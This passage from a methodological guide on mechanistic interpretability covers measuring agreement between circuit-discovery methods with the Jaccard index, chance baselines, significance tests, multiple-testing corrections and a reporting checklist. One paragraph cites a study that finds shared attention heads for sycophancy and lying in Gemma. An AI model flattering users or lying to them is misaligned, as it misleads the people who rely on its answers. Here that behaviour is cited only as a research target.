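| A probe is right where the model is wrong | The model lost the information, or the logits still contain it | Train a decoder on the logits and compare it with the probe on the same errors |

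## Measuring agreement between methods and reporting it

Researchers also use several methods to decide which components belong to a circuit in the first place. Each method nominates a set of heads, MLPs or connections. The usual measure of agreement between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of components they share divided by the total number of distinct components:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

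If two methods each select 26 heads and 13 heads are in both sets, there are 39 distinct heads and the index is 13/39 = 0.33.

### A protocol and its thresholds

Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* gives a step-by-step protocol. The researcher first sets a rule for which heads each method selects. For example, attribution patching selects the top fifth of heads by score, and activation patching selects every head whose effect is at least 10% of the full model's score. The researcher then calculates the index for every pair of methods. A value of 0.7 or more counts as strong convergence, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.1 to 0.4 as weak, and below 0.1 as near zero. If two methods from different families, such as interventions and weight analysis, score below 0.1, the claim counts as underdetermined until another experiment explains the disagreement.

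The project applied this protocol to its own circuits for subject–verb agreement and IOI. It compared the heads selected by attribution patching with those selected by a classifier that uses only a head's weights. The index was about zero for both tasks, so the project rates both claims as underdetermined.

This finding is hard to assess. The project's report template for the disagreement still has blanks where the components and the exact index should be. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* also estimates an index of about 0.67 for IOI between the weight classifier and activation patching. If both figures are right and refer to the same weight-based circuit, the index between activation patching and attribution patching can be at most 0.33, although attribution patching is supposed to approximate activation patching. The classifier also isn't fully independent of activation-based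 methods. According to Mechanistic Validity's *B09 — Weight Classifier*, it learns from circuits that those methods found, so some agreement with them would be unsurprising.

The thresholds have no stated derivation and vary within the project. *Construct Validity* uses boundaries of 0.6 and 0.3 and a pass mark of 0.5. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* calls 0.5 reasonable for circuits of up to 20 components, while Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* calls the same value strong convergence.

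### What chance alone produces

Two random sets A and B drawn from N components share |A||B|/N components on average. For two sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144, that is 26²/144 = 4.7 heads, which gives an index of 4.7/(52 − 4.7) = 0.10. The protocol's lowest threshold is therefore almost exactly the chance level for a circuit the size of the IOI circuit.

The chance level also depends on how many components each method selects. If both select a fraction f of the model, the chance level is roughly f/(2 − f), which is 0.11 for the top fifth of heads and 0.33 for the top half. If the sets differ in size, the index can't reach 1 even when one set contains the other. For example, a set of 10 heads entirely inside a set of 26 has an index of 10/26 = 0.38, which is below the moderate range.

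A hypergeometric test takes the sizes into account. For two random sets of 26 heads, the probability of sharing exactly k is

P(k) = C(26, k) × C(118, 26 − k) / C(144, 26)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one gives the p-value. A permutation test estimates the same probability by shuffling the labels of the heads many times, and a researcher can adapt it to stricter comparisons. Suppose both methods nominate heads only from the same four layers, perhaps because late layers have larger effects on the output. The fair comparison is then with random sets from those 48 heads.

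| Shared heads | Jaccard index | Protocol's label | Probability of at least this overlap, all 144 heads | Same, within 48 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | Weak | 0.53 | > 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.21 | Weak | 0.02 | > 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.41 | Moderate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.53 | Moderate | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02 |
| 22 | 0.73 | Strong | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

More than half of all random pairs would not get the "near zero" label. Two methods that agree only on the layers would have a 40% chance of reaching moderate convergence.

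*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the stricter test, which shuffles heads only within their own layers. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were also among the 15 most important for lying, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

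A small p-value shows only that the overlap is larger than expected under the chosen null model. The two methods share 9 of the 26 heads each selects. This overlap is significant compared with random selection from all 144 heads, but 17 of the heads each method selects are still not selected by the other.

### Agreement of a method with itself

Two methods can hardly agree with each other more closely than each agrees with its own results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits that the same procedure found on variants of a single task. The average index for the top 5% of connections ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, so a threshold of 0.7 between different methods would be unrealistic on such tasks.

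Small technical choices can also affect measured agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied dense and sparse versions of a transformer that chooses proof steps. The two versions' top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule can favour the same tied heads in both models, which creates agreement that the scores don't support. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to the random baseline.

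Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven analytic choices in the search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the type of ablation, the metric and the size threshold. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.14. Mahale describes this mean as about 45 times chance, based on circuits of the median size, 200 connections. But more than a quarter of the circuits had 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and two random sets that large have an index of 0.18. Averaged over the actual mix of sizes, the chance level is about 0.02, so the observed mean was roughly six times chance.

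### Several methods and several circuits

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares every combination of method and circuit, can reveal whether two methods simply pick the same heads for every task. Suppose a researcher uses activation patching and weight analysis to find circuits for IOI and the greater-than task, with these results:

| Comparison | Example | Jaccard index |
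|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, different methods | Patching and weights, both for IOI | 0.40 |
| Different circuits, same method | Patching for IOI and for greater-than | 0.55 |
| Different circuits, different methods | Patching for IOI, weights for greater-than | 0.20 |

Although 0.40 would count as moderate convergence on its own, the second row gives reason to doubt it. The heads that patching finds for two different tasks are more alike than the heads that the two methods find for the same task. Patching may favour certain heads, such as those with large outputs, regardless of the task.

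If the index in the third row were also 0.55, the two tasks might really share heads, or both methods might have the same bias. Adding an unrelated task would help distinguish these explanations, because a shared bias should produce overlap there too. Mechanistic Validity also requires the second row to exceed the third, but this shouldn't be a condition for validity, because a method with no bias of its own would make those two rows about equal.

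Few researchers have filled in such a matrix. Mechanistic Validity's version for these two methods and tasks has an estimate for only one of its six pairs, 0.61 for patching and weights on IOI. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) has a fuller matrix for a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. Circuits for the same mathematical operation overlapped most, whether the researchers used mean or resample ablation, which suggests that the results depend more on the operation than on the type of ablation. But the two types are so similar that their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

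The choice of methods therefore matters as much as the number of methods. *Construct Validity* rules out pairs such as zero ablation with mean ablation, and accepts attribution patching with a linear probe. The project also classes DAS as representational instead of causal, although DAS learns its directions from interventions. Agreement between DAS and activation patching could therefore reflect a dormant pathway that both activate.

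### Agreement about location and about content

The Jaccard index measures how much the components selected by two methods overlap, but not whether the methods detect the same information in them. A probe and an ablation can both select the same head even if they respond to different signals there, such as the name and position signals in IOI. To compare the information they detect, we have to test the same variable with both methods.

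Disagreement about location doesn't imply disagreement about content either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most token groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

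Mahale disputes that this explains the variation among IOI circuits, because the circuits got different prompts right. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and pairs of similar size agreed on about 92% of prompts. For those circuits, a low kappa mainly shows that their few errors fell on different prompts, and is weak evidence that they reached the right answers in different ways.

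The heads identified from weights and those identified by attribution have near-zero overlap. To investigate this, Mechanistic Validity proposes in *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* running DAS and activation patching on both sets of heads, which would test both location and content. If the weight-based heads do no better than random directions under DAS, the classifier is probably wrong. If they carry the variable but patching them has little effect, the two methods have found different properties.

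Researchers can also compare layer profiles by adding up each method's scores within every layer and correlating the totals. If one method selects heads 1 and 2 in layer 9 and another selects heads 3 and 4 in the same layer, the Jaccard index is 0 but the profiles match. Researchers can use these profiles to compare patching with probes, RSA and CKA, which usually score whole layers. For probes, the increase in accuracy at each layer is more suitable than accuracy itself, which can stay high in later layers.

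GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so a correlation between layer profiles is imprecise. Neighbouring layers also often have similar scores, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. Profiles can disagree as much as sets do. In Mahale's study, 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

### Multiple tests, seeds and baselines

If no head in GPT-2 small had any effect, testing all 144 at the 0.05 level would still produce about seven false positives on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this problem in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers correlated each principal component at each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05.

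The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035 here. Since the smallest p-value from B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), a permutation test then needs at least 2,879 shuffles, compared with 19 for a single test. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) applied this correction in a search for GPT-2 heads that detect repeated tokens. Four heads stood out, but a further control showed that one of them attended to all earlier text, repeated or not, which is a confound that correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove.

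Choosing a cutoff after seeing the results is also a form of multiple testing. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested whether four heads in Gemma 4 31B identified by ablation also scored highly for copying text. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads, the cutoff chosen in advance, with a p-value of 0.0013. With a cutoff of 15, only one of the four was included, and the p-value was 0.28. To account for the choice of score and cutoff, the researchers then took the best result across three scores and three cutoffs for each shuffled dataset, which raised the p-value to 0.013. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows the same principle by repeating the whole selection procedure on shuffled labels, with separate data for selection and evaluation.

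Random seeds can affect which prompts a researcher samples, where a DAS search starts, or how the model was trained, and repeating an analysis over one of these doesn't measure the variation due to the others. Mechanistic Validity recommends at least 100 resamples of the prompts and three seeds, but even that can miss most of the uncertainty if it comes from other choices, such as the metric. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its layers and size, and found that two statements differed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the seed, which determined the prompts, lowered this to 73.1%, while fixing the metric lowered it to 59.4%.

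Null baselines need to match the claim being tested. *Dead Salmons* suggests several besides fully random weights, including resetting one block of the network, using a partly trained model, and rotating the activations at random. Rotation can test claims about individual neurons, but it can't serve as a baseline for ridge probes, Euclidean RSA or linear CKA because it doesn't change their scores.

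*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a misleading hint in the prompt. In one model, changing activations along a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than changing them along random directions with matched geometry. But directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it was not specific to the hint.

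### Stating the assumptions

Every causal conclusion from these methods needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect shows what the researcher claims. One such assumption for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu published two audits of how often interpretability papers state such assumptions.

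The first covered ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of IOI. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight treated a score such as faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour) as support for a causal claim without clearly separating the score from the assumptions behind the claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

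The second audit used two coders and 30 papers, and also found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. It is rarely possible to tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so the second audit adds little to the first. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

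The disclosure norm that Lin and Liu propose doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Another safeguard is to state in advance what would refute the claim. *Construct Validity* asks for a metric, a threshold and a dataset, and says that no published circuit paper is known to have given all three beforehand. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* reports a study of small recurrent networks in which 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set before the tests.

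### A checklist for authors and reviewers

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The items below are a minimum for a study that combines several methods.

1. **Claim.** Name the task variable, the site or circuit, and the range of prompts. Say whether the circuit creates the variable, organises its activations by it, or carries a variable that the model relies on.
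2. **Assumptions.** List what must be true for each method to support the claim, mark the assumptions that several methods share, and test at least one.
3. **Settings.** Fix the ablation type, metric, cutoff and rule for ties before looking at the evaluation prompts. Report how the result changes under other reasonable choices.
4. **Overlap.** Publish every method's list of components, with the Jaccard index, its chance level and a test that compares heads within layers.
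5. **Comparisons.** Report how well each method agrees with itself on new prompts, and how much its circuits overlap for different tasks.
6. **Tests and baselines.** Count every head, layer, score and cutoff tried, including abandoned ones, and correct for them. Use a baseline that lacks the claimed variable but goes through the same analysis.
7. **Disagreements.** Report them alongside the agreements, with the experiment that would explain them.
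8. **Refuting result.** Give the metric, threshold and dataset in advance. For the claim that a direction carries the position signal GPT-2 small uses in IOI, the refuting result could be that swapping it changes fewer than 10% of answers on 1,000 new prompts, while patching the whole activation changes at least half.
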